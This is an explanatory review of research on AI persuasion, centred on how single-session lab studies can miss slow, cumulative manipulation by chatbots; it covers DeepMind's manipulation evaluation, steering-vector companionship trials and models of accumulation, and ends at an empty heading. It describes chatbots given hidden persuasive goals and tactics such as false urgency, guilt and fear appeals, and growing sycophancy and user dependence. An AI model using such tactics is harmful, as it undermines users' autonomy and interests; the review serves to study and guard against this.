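# Detecting slow, long-run manipulation effects in laboratory studies of AI persuasion

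## What counts as a slow manipulation effect, and how AI persuasion is usually tested

Research on AI persuasion measures how much conversations with an AI system, usually a chatbot built on a large language model, change what people believe and do. In most experiments, a paid volunteer talks to a chatbot once, for a few minutes, and answers questions straight afterwards. Outside the laboratory, people may talk to the same assistant for months. The usual experiment could entirely miss an influence that builds up over those months, and detecting it takes a different kind of study.

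### Persuasion, manipulation and slow effects

Persuasion is any attempt to change what a person believes or does. A fitness coach who shows a client the medical evidence for regular exercise is persuading them. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning, for example through deception or hidden aims. A coach who shames the client about their body is manipulating them. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) use the coach example in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* to show that one conversation often contains both honest argument and manipulation, so the distinction is clear in theory but hard to apply in practice. When someone changes their mind after a mixed conversation, researchers cannot tell from the new answer on a rating scale which part changed it.

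A slow effect is a change that is absent or too small to detect after one session and becomes detectable after repeated exposure or delay. Suppose an AI diet coach never shames anyone but makes a small remark each week about how badly the client judges food. Nothing has changed after the first week, but after three months the client checks with the coach before every meal.

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader term, longitudinal effects, for impacts that "become more pronounced, or only surface" as the period of interaction grows. This term includes effects that are plain on day one and then grow, which the definition of a slow effect excludes. That definition also excludes effects that appear at once and merely last. Whether an effect is "too small to detect" depends partly on the study. A shift of two points on a 100-point scale may be undetectable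 with 200 participants and obvious with 10,000. So before calling an effect slow, a researcher has to show that the early measurement could have detected it.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm comes from how the AI influences someone. If it exploits a bias or misrepresents the facts, it damages that person's ability to decide for themselves, even if they aren't persuaded. Outcome harm occurs when the influence leaves the person poorer, sicker, or acting against their own interests.

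Process harm and outcome harm can each occur without the other. An AI might cause outcome harm without process harm if it uses only sound evidence to persuade someone to eat a healthier diet, and the diet turns into an eating disorder. An AI that invents a deadline to rush someone into buying a product causes process harm even if the product turns out to suit them well.

Researchers can look for process harm in a transcript on the day of the conversation, but outcome harm may take months to develop. A study that stops after ten minutes has to use a stand-in for outcome harm, such as a changed rating or a small payment.

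### The single-session study

In a single-session study, each participant has one conversation with the AI and is measured right after it. Researchers usually start by asking participants for a rating, such as their support for a policy from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign each person to a persuasive chatbot or to a control group, which might discuss something unrelated, talk to a neutral chatbot or read a text. Afterwards everyone gives the rating again, and the researchers compare the groups. They need a control group because people's answers also change for reasons other than persuasion, such as having thought about the question for ten minutes. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a difference between them afterwards is evidence that the persuasive conversation caused it.

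In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), UK participants could exchange between two and ten turns with the chatbot, and the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The study examined persuasion, not manipulation in the strict sense.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders, from seven studies with 17,422 participants. In seven of the 12, participants read a single message and had no conversation. Ten of the 12 measured attitudes or ratings of the message, one measured intentions and one measured behaviour.

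Studies report their effects in several units. The simplest is the percentage point, the difference between two percentages, so a rise from 35% to 65% is 30 percentage points. Rating scales differ in length, so researchers often convert changes into standard deviations (SD), where one SD is the typical spread of answers on that scale. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a single openly persuasive conversation, included for comparison, moved opinion by 0.36 SD. That was about half a point on a five-point scale, or 21 percentage points when the researchers recast one question as a yes-or-no vote.

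In longer studies, a panel is a group of people measured repeatedly over time, and each round of measurement is a wave. For example, the participants in a month-long trial of relationship-seeking AI form a panel. The term hardly applies to people who rate a policy twice within 15 minutes.

The intent-to-treat effect is the average effect of being assigned to a treatment, whether or not the person received it. The distinction barely matters in a single session, where nearly everyone assigned to a conversation has one, but it matters a great deal over weeks. In the study by Velez and colleagues, only 60% of the people assigned to hidden persuasion ever had a conversation in which the target topic came up, and the intent-to-treat effect also averages over the other 40%.

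### Google DeepMind's study of harmful manipulation

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) is the most elaborate example of the design. It tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in nine studies, one for each combination of three domains (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India).

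Participants first gave a view on a 0–100 scale. Depending on the domain, they rated a policy such as live facial recognition for police, split an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements. Chance then placed about a third of them in each of three groups:

- Under explicit steering, the model's hidden instructions gave it a side to argue for and told it to use specific manipulative tactics.
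- Under non-explicit steering, the instructions gave it the same covert goal but no tactics, and told it not to deceive or invent misinformation.
- The control group met no AI. They turned over cards of written arguments or reviews that favoured one side.

The conversations lasted at least five turns. Participants then gave their view again and faced two decisions that seemed to have real consequences. One was a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or asking to see an adviser. The other involved money: donating part of their bonus to a campaign group, staking a bonus on their investment strategy, or giving up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, and participants learned of the deception in a compulsory debriefing.

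For people who began on the opposite side from the model or the cards, the researchers counted a flip if the second rating crossed the midpoint. For people who began neutral or in agreement, they counted a strengthened belief if the rating moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Both thresholds are demanding. Someone who moves from 30 to 45 counts as unmoved, even though a slow effect might produce a shift like that in its first week.

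The percentages below follow from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues published, with the three countries combined.

| Outcome | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: flipped belief | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: staked bonus money | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Public policy: flipped belief | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Public policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
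| Health: flipped belief | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The AI did best in finance, where it flipped about 30 percentage points more people than the cards did. Under explicit steering, 327 people flipped and 175 did not, compared with 153 and 282 with the cards. The paper reports this as an odds ratio of 3.44, which is easy to misread as "three times as many people". The odds of flipping were 3.44 times as high with the AI, while the share of people who flipped was less than twice as high, at about 65% compared with 35%.

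The model was weakest in health, where, under non-explicit steering, it was significantly worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs people already held. People's use of money changed along with their beliefs only in finance; the small differences in donations and supplement trials could be due to chance. Results also varied by country, with India usually differing from both the UK and the US.

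These numbers understate the effect of a conversation in one respect, because the control group read cards that were themselves one-sided persuasion. The comparison measures only what a conversation adds to a biased text. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was 41% more persuasive than a static message from the same model. At that ratio, a comparison with people who read the message would miss about 70% of the conversation's effect, though the ratio may not hold for other topics and models. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that unusually convincing cards partly explain the weak result in health.

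### More tactics, not reliably more success

To measure process harm, the DeepMind team had a second language model search the public policy transcripts for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It flagged 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. These rates are approximate because the automated judge was correct about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on deliberately hard ones.

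In the public policy conversations, explicit steering produced more than three times the rate of manipulative replies, but none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two AI groups. Across all three domains, 3 of the 12 comparisons differed significantly, all in favour of explicit steering. Two of these were in health, where the gap in flipped beliefs was 14 percentage points. It would therefore be too strong to conclude that manipulative tactics never help, particularly as the team did not count tactics in the finance and health conversations.

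Participants changed less in the direction the model was pushing when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it attacked an out-group or tried to make them doubt the sources around them. These are correlations. Fear may put people off, or the model may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had found something similar in a smaller study. Their 233 participants rated four options in each of several hypothetical dilemmas, talked to a chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. In emotional dilemmas, such as a quarrel with a close friend, 42.3% of decisions shifted to a harmful option when the chatbot had a hidden goal, compared with 12.8% when the chatbot was neutral. When the chatbot had both a hidden goal and a catalogue of psychological tactics,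 41.5% shifted. But the groups averaged fewer than 40 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest added effect from the tactics.

In the emotional dilemmas, harmful shifts became somewhat more common as participants worked through the scenarios, and Sabour and colleagues suggest that wariness of the AI's advice may fade with time. The trend covers only three conversations and falls just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06), so it is little more than a reason to look for slow effects in a longer study.

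### What the stated limitations leave out

Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their study is removed from real-world settings, causes no real harm, covers individuals and not groups, uses only text, and omits contexts such as companionship and mental health. They do not list the single session, the short conversation or the lack of follow-up as limitations. In the company's announcement, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) warns that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. King lists higher stakes, audio, video, images and AI agents as planned extensions, but not longer exposure.

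The omission is odd because two of the study's researchers, Akbulut and El-Sayed, had already described the risk. El-Sayed and colleagues argued in 2024 that prolonged interaction lets an AI persuade in "small and sometimes unnoticeable increments", and gave this as one of three reasons why persuasion by generative AI is a new kind of problem. Mitchell and colleagues, several of them also at Google, cite the DeepMind study as an example of work focused on manipulation visible within a session. Both halves of the DeepMind test could miss influence spread over many conversations, because any one transcript might contain too few tactics for the judge to flag and any one rating might move too little to count as a flip.

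The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative AI practices that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, and the explanatory text in the European Commission's *Recital 29* includes "harms that may be accumulated over time". It adds that a provider need not have intended the harm. Google DeepMind uses its single-session method to test models such as Gemini 3 Pro for harmful manipulation, but a low score on that test provides little evidence about cumulative harm.

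## Why an effect might take weeks to appear, and what its time course would look like

An assistant could influence someone slowly for several reasons, each implying a different time course. If every conversation has a small lasting effect, opinions should drift steadily and then level off. If the conversations mainly build trust, opinions might not move until the assistant recommends something. A study that times its measurements for one of these patterns could miss the other. Most of the classic evidence predates chatbots and comes from research on propaganda, advertising and memory. It concerns persuasion, or belief change without a persuader, rather than manipulation in the strict sense.

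### Small doses that add up

Perhaps people forget part of each week's influence and keep the rest. A short equation describes this:

A(t) = r·A(t−1) + b·d(t)

Here A(t) is attitude change by the end of week t, compared with similar people who did not receive the influence. The dose, d(t), could be the number of conversations that week in which the assistant pushes its view, and b is the effect of each conversation. Weekly retention, r, is the share of last week's attitude change that remains a week later.

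Suppose the dose is the same every week. After one week the change is b·d. A week later r·b·d of that remains, and the assistant adds another b·d. Continuing in this way gives

A(t) = b·d·(1 + r + r² + … + rᵗ⁻¹) = b·d·(1 − rᵗ)/(1 − r)

As long as r is below 1, rᵗ shrinks towards zero and the change approaches a ceiling of b·d/(1 − r), where the amount that fades each week equals the amount the assistant adds.

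In a hypothetical example, an assistant's weekly push, b·d, is 0.02 SD, or half a point on a 0–100 scale where answers have an SD of 25 points.

| Weekly retention (r) | After 1 week | After 8 weeks | Ceiling | Weeks to reach 90% of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.02 SD | 0.11 SD | 0.20 SD | 22 |
| 0.8 | 0.02 SD | 0.08 SD | 0.10 SD | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 SD | 0.04 SD | 0.04 SD | 4 |

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.02 SD, a study needs about 39,000 people in each group, assuming a two-sided test at the 5% level and no adjustment for people's starting opinions. After eight weeks with a retention of 0.9, about 1,200 per group would be enough. With a retention of 0.5, the study would need nearly 10,000 per group however long it ran. The same weekly effect could therefore build up clearly over time or stay too small to detect in practice, depending on how much people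 retain. Raising retention from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the ceiling by five, as would having five times as many conversations.

It is hard to show that effects accumulate. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) note in *Dynamic Persuasion* that researchers and pundits have generally accepted that the effects of partisan media add up over repeated exposures, but they call this an assumption. The equation also makes the strong assumptions that the fortieth conversation works exactly as well as the first and that the rate of forgetting stays constant. The mechanisms below mostly work by changing b, r or d over time.

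### Claims that feel truer with repetition

An assistant could change beliefs without arguing for anything, just by repeating a statement. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated the effect at 0.37 SD after correcting for the inflated results that small studies tend to produce.

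A typical experiment repeats a statement once, within half an hour. In *The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings*, Fazio, Pillai and Patel came closer to daily life by texting trivia statements to 435 Americans over 15 days. Some of the statements were false, such as "Lima is the capital of Chile." Participants saw each statement 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times, including once in the final survey, where they rated its truth on a six-point scale.

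Belief rose with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from one exposure to two raised it as much as going from eight to sixteen. Over the whole range, the gain was between 0.7 and 1 point, depending on how one reads the paper's description of its statistical coding. For comparison, participants rated true statements 0.93 points higher than false ones.

The illusory truth effect grows logarithmically with repetition, so it never quite levels off, but most of the increase comes early. If an assistant repeated the same claim every day, a study should be able to detect the effect within days. This makes illusory truth a weaker candidate for a slow effect, unless the assistant makes the claim only occasionally.

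Fazio and colleagues also varied the schedule. Some statements arrived on consecutive days just before the survey, while others arrived at intervals across the two weeks. The accumulation equation predicts more belief in the more recent statements, because people had less time to forget them. The difference was 0.08 points in that direction, which could easily be chance.

Asking participants to rate the target claims at the start of a study could suppress the effect being studied. When participants judged a statement's truth the first time they saw it, the later effect of repetition was only 0.10 SD, compared with 0.42 SD when they did an unrelated task instead. Ye and colleagues report that this reduction seems to fade after about two days, so it should matter less in a study lasting weeks.

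### Trust in a familiar source

In persuasion experiments in the 1950s, the same kind of message changed more minds when researchers attributed it to a trustworthy source. An assistant might become a trusted source by helping someone with recipes and spreadsheets for three months. Its opinion on a pension plan would then influence that person more than on the first day.

In the equation, trust raises b over time, so the curve starts shallow and gets steeper. In an extreme case, the assistant exerts no influence for months and then makes a single recommendation. A weekly attitude survey would show a flat line until then, even though the person was becoming easier to persuade. To detect this change, researchers would have to randomly assign who gets experience with the assistant, then give the same persuasive message to new and experienced users.

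Familiarity alone probably cannot keep raising trust for long. *A Re-Examination of the Mere Exposure Effect* (Montoya, Horton and colleagues, 2017) analysed 268 curves from 81 articles and found that liking rises with repeated exposure and then falls. But trust in an assistant that keeps giving correct answers could follow a different curve, because users also gain evidence that it is reliable.

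### Attachment and dependence

The most detailed evidence on how people's feelings about a chatbot change comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In their trial, which measured attachment and appeal but not persuasion, 2,028 UK adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking, meaning warm, personal and inclined to talk as if it had feelings. They also randomly assigned participants to emotional or political topics, and to a model with or without access to their earlier chats.

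Participants rated, on a 100-point scale, how sad they felt when conversations ended. Their ratings rose by an average of 1.92 points a week across all versions of the chatbot, and faster with the relationship-seeking ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. Attachment may not show until something threatens it, so a study that never interrupts access could underestimate it.

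Reliance, which covered wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and acting on its advice, grew more gradually. People assigned to emotional topics scored 7.2 points higher than those assigned to political topics after one week, and 10.1 points higher after four.

Kirk and colleagues also ran a separate trial in which 1,506 people had one conversation. A month later, those who had talked to a relationship-seeking chatbot were no more interested in future AI companionship than those who had talked to a distant one. In the trial with daily conversations, the gap between these two groups was 5.8 points after a month. This pattern fits a slow effect, though the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials.

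Attachment to a chatbot could change a user's attitudes indirectly, both by making influence more effective, as trust does, and by increasing the dose, because attached users come back more often. Suppose each unit of attitude change leads to enough extra use to add c units the following week. The equation becomes A(t) = (r + c)·A(t−1) + b·d, and the ceiling becomes b·d/(1 − r − c). In the invented example with r = 0.9, setting c to 0.05 doubles the ceiling from 0.20 to 0.40 SD. If c reaches 0.10, the equation has no ceiling, although a real user's time and remaining room for attitude change would eventually limit the effect. A trial that prescribes one short conversation a day cannot detect this feedback loop, because it fixes the dose.

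### Fewer second opinions

People often discuss a doubtful idea with a friend or a doctor, and those conversations can undo an assistant's influence. As someone takes more of their questions to the assistant, they have fewer of those conversations. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s, participants gave an obviously wrong answer about a third of the time when everyone else in the room gave it, but far less often when even one other person disagreed with the group.

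Losing human advisers would mainly raise the retention rate, r. In the invented example, raising a person's retention rate from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the ceiling on the effect from 0.04 SD to 0.20 SD, even though the assistant says the same things. The first sign would be a change in whom people consult, possibly weeks before their opinions moved.

There is little direct evidence that this happens. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking AI had no detectable effect on a combined measure of loneliness and social connectedness after a month. But that measure is only loosely related to the question, because someone can see their sister as much as before and still stop asking her for advice about money.

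### The sleeper effect

During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and colleagues showed US soldiers an army propaganda film and measured their opinions either five days or nine weeks later. The film's effect was larger after nine weeks. Researchers named this the sleeper effect. In the standard account, people hear a convincing argument but discount it because they distrust the source. Later they remember the argument but forget why they doubted it.

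Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled 72 data sets on people who had received a message along with a reason to doubt it. On average, persuasion rose by 0.08 SD between the immediate and later measurements. But people who had received no message moved by the same amount, so on average there was no real delayed gain. Among people who heard the message from a credible source, persuasion fell by 0.21 SD.

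Persuasion rose by 0.25 SD after a delay when people learned the reason for doubt after the message and had both the motivation and the knowledge to think about the arguments. It did not rise when the reason for doubt came first.

The accumulation equation cannot produce a rise after exposure stops. It takes two opposing effects that fade at different speeds:

A(t) = m·pᵗ − c·qᵗ

In this equation, m is the initial effect of the message, c is now the initial effect of the doubt, and p and q are their weekly retention rates. Suppose, as an invented example, that the message and the doubt each have an initial effect of 0.30 SD, and that each week the message retains 90% of its effect and the doubt retains 50%. The two cancel on the first day, so a single-session study finds no effect. The net effect is 0.12 SD after one week, peaks at 0.18 SD after three weeks, and falls to 0.13 SD after eight.

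Chatbots often display a notice that they can make mistakes. Because the notice is on the screen before the conversation starts, it resembles the conditions in which no sleeper effect appeared. It is more worrying when people learn of a reason for doubt later, for example when a friend says the chatbot is unreliable, or when a researcher explains at the end of an experiment that the chatbot had a hidden aim.

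### An assistant that learns about its user

Over months of conversation, an assistant could gather information about a person's worries, finances and the sort of argument that usually convinces them. Each attempt at persuasion might therefore work better than the last, with the biggest improvements early on, when conversations add the most new information.

So far, the evidence for a large effect is weak. Argyle et al. (2025) found that tailoring AI messages to individuals did not persuade them much more than a single generic message. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants noticed when the chatbot had access to earlier chats, rating its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the version without access. But memory had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the chatbot, and made it seem only slightly more like a friend.

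Neither result rules out the mechanism. A tailored political message draws on far less information than months of private conversation would provide, and the chatbot in the trial was not using its memory to persuade anyone. A direct test would give two groups the same number of persuasive conversations but let the assistant remember past conversations with only one group. If learning about users makes the assistant more persuasive, the difference in persuasion between the groups should widen over time.

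### What works against a slow effect

The equation models forgetting with a constant r, but real forgetting slows over time. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, measured the illusory truth effect in 567 people at four delays. On a seven-point scale, people rated repeated statements 0.68 points truer than new ones immediately, 0.39 points truer after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month. About 40% of the effect remained after the first week, and roughly 80% of what was left remained after each further week of the month.

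This matters when someone uses a short follow-up to predict the result of a long study. Suppose the weekly push of 0.02 SD faded in the same way. A researcher who measured retention once, after a week, would estimate r at 0.4 and predict a ceiling of 0.03 SD. But if the slower rate continues, what remains of all the past weekly pushes adds up to a ceiling of about 0.06 SD. Most of the buildup over months comes from the slow-fading part, which a one-week follow-up barely reveals.

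Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013) similarly found, in *How Quickly We Forget*, that most of the effect of campaign advertising disappeared quickly, but that some of it lasted at least six weeks in the 2000 US presidential race. By contrast, an article in Communication Currents describes a study of repeated news framing, in which articles presented an issue from a particular angle, where the effects had disappeared entirely after six weeks.

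Some apparent forgetting may have another cause. Coppock, in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, describes the possibility that participants at first give the answer they think the researchers want, then stop when they no longer feel pressure to. In that case the first measurement was too high, and the genuine change faded less than the figures suggest.

Habituation lowers b instead. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants at first rated relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than distant ones, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth session. *Advertising Repetition* (2015), a meta-analysis of experiments, found that attitudes peaked at about ten exposures to an ad. Someone who talks to an assistant every weekday reaches ten conversations in two weeks. But a chatbot, unlike an ad, can vary its wording, and people may still take its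 advice even if they find it less engaging.

Rival information pushes the person in the opposite direction. If news and friends pull the person back by 0.01 SD a week, the net push in the example halves, and so does the ceiling. Specific corrections can have a larger effect. Ye and colleagues found that when experiments gave people cues that a statement was false, repetition made it seem slightly less true than a new statement. Laboratory studies usually leave out rival information, so their estimates of b and r may be too high for everyday life.

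People may also notice the influence and resist it. *Forewarned and forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) describes an earlier synthesis of 12 studies in which a warning before a message reduced persuasion. The average correlation was 0.18, or a little over a third of an SD. That is much larger than the weekly push in the example, so noticing the influence once could cancel months of gradual change.

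Resistance should make an individual's answers drop suddenly. But if different people become suspicious in different weeks, the group average will decline smoothly and look like forgetting. Suspicion may also protect people better against arguments than against familiarity. Ye and colleagues found that warning participants that some statements could be false did not reliably reduce the illusory truth effect.

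### Telling the mechanisms apart

Many of these time courses would give the same results in a study that surveys participants only at the start and after eight weeks. Researchers could not distinguish steady accumulation from a late jump, or either from an effect that peaked in week three and had already begun to fade. The most informative observations require additional survey waves or a second random assignment.

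| Mechanism | Expected time course | Observation that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Small doses that add up | Rises quickly at first, then levels off | The gap from the control group grows over several waves, then shrinks after the influence stops |
| Repetition | Rises with the logarithm of the number of exposures | People believe repeated claims more than matched new ones, even without arguments for them |
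| Growing trust | Flat or shallow, then steeper | The same message persuades people more if they have had weeks of neutral use |
| Attachment and dependence | Builds over weeks, and may jump when access is about to end | Use increases when people can choose their own dose, and distress rises when access is interrupted |
| Loss of human advisers | Consultation changes first and opinions later | People ask fewer humans for advice, and later retain more of each push |
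| Sleeper effect | Rises after exposure has ended, then fades | Persuasion grows with no new dose and no similar rise in the control group, as people forget why they doubted the source |
| Learning about the user | Each push works better, with smaller gains over time | The gap widens between assistants with and without memory at an equal dose |
| Forgetting | Falls fast at first, then slowly | Several follow-ups without further exposure show a shrinking effect |
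| Habituation | Rises, then flattens or falls during exposure | A new style or topic restores the effect |
| Rival information | A lower ceiling, with dips after opposing messages | The effect is smaller in people assigned to receive opposing information |
| Resistance | A sudden drop in individual answers | The drop follows the week in which a person first reports suspicion |

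## What a single session misses

Most of the mechanisms that could produce a slow effect need a second conversation, a shared history, time to act on a new belief, or the prospect of losing the assistant. A session of 5 to 20 minutes provides none of these, and few studies of people and AI provide any. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) classified 370 results from experiments in which people made decisions with an AI system's help, and 332 came from single-session studies. Those experiments measured how well people performed, not whether the AI persuaded them, but most persuasion experiments also use a single session.

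### What happens outside the session

A study with one conversation can estimate how much that conversation changed someone, but not how much of the change lasts until the next conversation or whether the next one has a larger or smaller effect. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Gausen (2025) said that influence "accumulates with time". This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the talk's only multi-week trial measured attachment, so the hypothesis is still largely untested for persuasion.

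A single session also misses how people's attitudes and behavior toward an assistant change as they get to know it. In *Tailored to you* (2026), an experiment with several sessions, participants in every group rated the chatbot as more competent and more useful over time. They also felt closer to it and volunteered more about themselves.

Some trust forms much faster than that. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) followed people through four rounds of discussion with an AI persuader, with feedback along the way. In the first round, a helpful assistant persuaded 80% of the people who disagreed with it, and by the fourth it persuaded 95%. An unhelpful one fell from 56% to 35%. So a short study can capture trust that rests on quick, clear feedback, but people rarely get such feedback on advice about a pension or a marriage.

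Participants have also used chatbots before. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) found that people's early responses to a new companion largely mirrored their experience with the ones they already used. A long study may therefore add little for a researcher who wants to know how people see their existing AI companions. But a single session isn't much help in studying a new assistant whose influence depends on what it does over the following months.

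A single session can also end before a belief has had time to affect behaviour. Someone whom a chatbot persuades to retire early can't act on it before the closing questionnaire, and the petitions and donations used as stand-ins for such decisions can overstate the persuader's influence. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an AI raised more real donations on the spot than professional canvassers did, but about four and a half months later it had no detectable effect on a new donation decision. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) raises a similar concern. After one short session of sharing emotions with an AI, people became more likely to choose an AI over a human for the next one, but they chose immediately, so the choice may have reflected only what was freshest in their minds. The researchers then ran a month-long study for this reason.

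### Taking the assistant away

A participant who has used a chatbot for ten minutes loses almost nothing when access stops. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an outage of the companion app Character.AI, during which posts in its Reddit community rose to more than 30 times the usual hourly rate. Many people posting during outages described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep. People who post during an outage are probably the most attached, so their posts are weak evidence about the typical user.

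Researchers can also remove access on purpose. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), ten South Korean workers who relied on language models stopped using them for four days and opened an online diary whenever they felt the urge to use a model. Ten people are far too few to estimate an effect, but recording urges is a good way to observe a habit that people may not notice while they have access.

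In a large randomised study, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, either for two weeks or, in the control group, for a single day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group during the two weeks, and the difference was 0.16 SD a fortnight after people were free to resume. Feelings of competence and autonomy differed between the groups only at that later survey, by 0.18 SD each, so a study that ended with the intervention would have missed those differences.

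In the study by Zhao and colleagues, when people stopped, their loneliness fell more, relative to the control group, if they had older ChatGPT accounts than if they were newer users. The time people usually spent with AI each day made no detectable difference. A laboratory study can easily vary daily use but can't give participants a two-year history with an assistant. The study did not randomly assign account age, however, and people who signed up early may differ from later users in other ways.

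The trial also provides a little evidence that assistants replace human advisers. In 7.7% of written answers, people in the two-week group described turning to friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Unequal bonuses and dropout rates weaken the trial's results. The two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for complying, while the control group could earn only $5.71. By the end, 26% of the control group had dropped out, compared with 14% of the others. The trial did not measure persuasion.

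### The trial by Kirk and colleagues

The most direct test of what repeated sessions add is a trial that Kirk and colleagues at Oxford and AISI ran between April and June 2025. They varied both how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship and how often people used it. The earlier discussion of attachment drew on some of the trial's results.

The 2,028 people in the main trial were asked to talk with a chatbot every weekday for four weeks, rate it after each conversation, and answer questions about attachment on Fridays. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 91% reached the last day, which is unusually low dropout for a month of daily tasks. The 1,506 people in the parallel trial had a single session and answered a survey about a month later.

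To set the strength of the relationship-seeking behaviour, the researchers changed the model's internal activity. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, then transforms those numbers in many steps before it produces the next word. Kirk and colleagues used about 16,000 training examples, each contrasting a warm, personal reply with a distant one, to find a pattern of numbers that made warm replies more likely when they added it partway through. Subtracting the pattern made distant replies more likely. Researchers call such a pattern a steering vector. It works rather like a dial, and the trial used five settings:

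- −1, with the full pattern subtracted, which made the chatbot cold and formal
- −0.5
- 0, the unmodified model
- +0.5
- +1, with the full pattern added, which made it very warm

A written instruction to "be warm" would have been simpler, but users can talk a chatbot out of its instructions. When the team simulated users who asked the chatbot to change its manner midway, models following written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point. In a month-long study, participants who gradually reshape their chatbot end up with a different treatment from the one the researchers assigned.

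Making the chatbot warmer also made it more sycophantic, or more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Its rate of sycophancy rose from 37% to 89% across a slightly wider range of warmth settings than the trial used. People with the warmer chatbots may have become attached partly because those chatbots agreed with them more.

### Liking and wanting

Kirk and colleagues borrow a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, and wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but a heavy smoker may crave cigarettes while enjoying them less and less. Researchers can measure liking well enough in a single session, but they can learn little about wanting, which shows only after someone has gone without the experience for a while.

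The relationship-seeking chatbots (+0.5 and +1) began 11 points ahead of the distant ones (−0.5 and −1) in engagement, but over twenty conversations their lead shrank to 4 points. About half of the change came from people tiring of the relationship-seeking chatbots, and half from their growing fonder of the distant ones. People rated the two kinds about equally helpful throughout. A company that chose between them after one session would therefore overestimate how much people prefer the relationship-seeking kind in the long run.

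By contrast, sadness about the conversations ending differed more between users of warm and distant chatbots as the weeks passed. The gap averaged 6 points and, judging by the published coefficients, widened by roughly 0.9 points a week, or just under 3 points between the first Friday and the last. The statistical evidence that it widened is weak (p = 0.045).

The question also changed meaning in the final week. Each Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". On the first three Fridays, the conversations were due to resume on Monday, but by the fourth they had ended permanently. The jump in sadness that week could therefore mean that attachment had been building unseen, or only that a permanent ending is sadder than a weekend break. The researchers could have separated these explanations by telling a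 randomly chosen group after one week that their access was ending.

People's sense that the chatbot understood them fell by 1.7 points a week, and fell faster with the warm chatbots. Their ratings of the chatbot as a friend or a tool showed no trend. The warm chatbots were rated 14 points closer to "friend" across the month, and the difference was already there at the first weekly survey. This is probably not a slow effect, but without a rating on the first day, we can't tell whether it took one conversation or five.

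Gausen summarised the findings as people seeking more AI companionship while enjoying it less, which slightly overstates the data. Participants rated how likely they were to seek companionship from AI in future, not whether they had sought it, and their enjoyment of the warm chatbots fell by only about 3 points out of 100.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for the pattern in individuals and classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimated that one extra person would fall into this group for every 23 who used a warm chatbot instead of a distant one. The estimate rose to one in 11 when they compared people who discussed emotional topics with a warm chatbot to people who discussed politics with a distant one. But the classification uses only the direction of each person's trend, so a half-point drop in liking counts the same as a collapse. And since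 sadness jumped for most people in the last week, most were classified as wanting the chatbot more.

### The goodbye test

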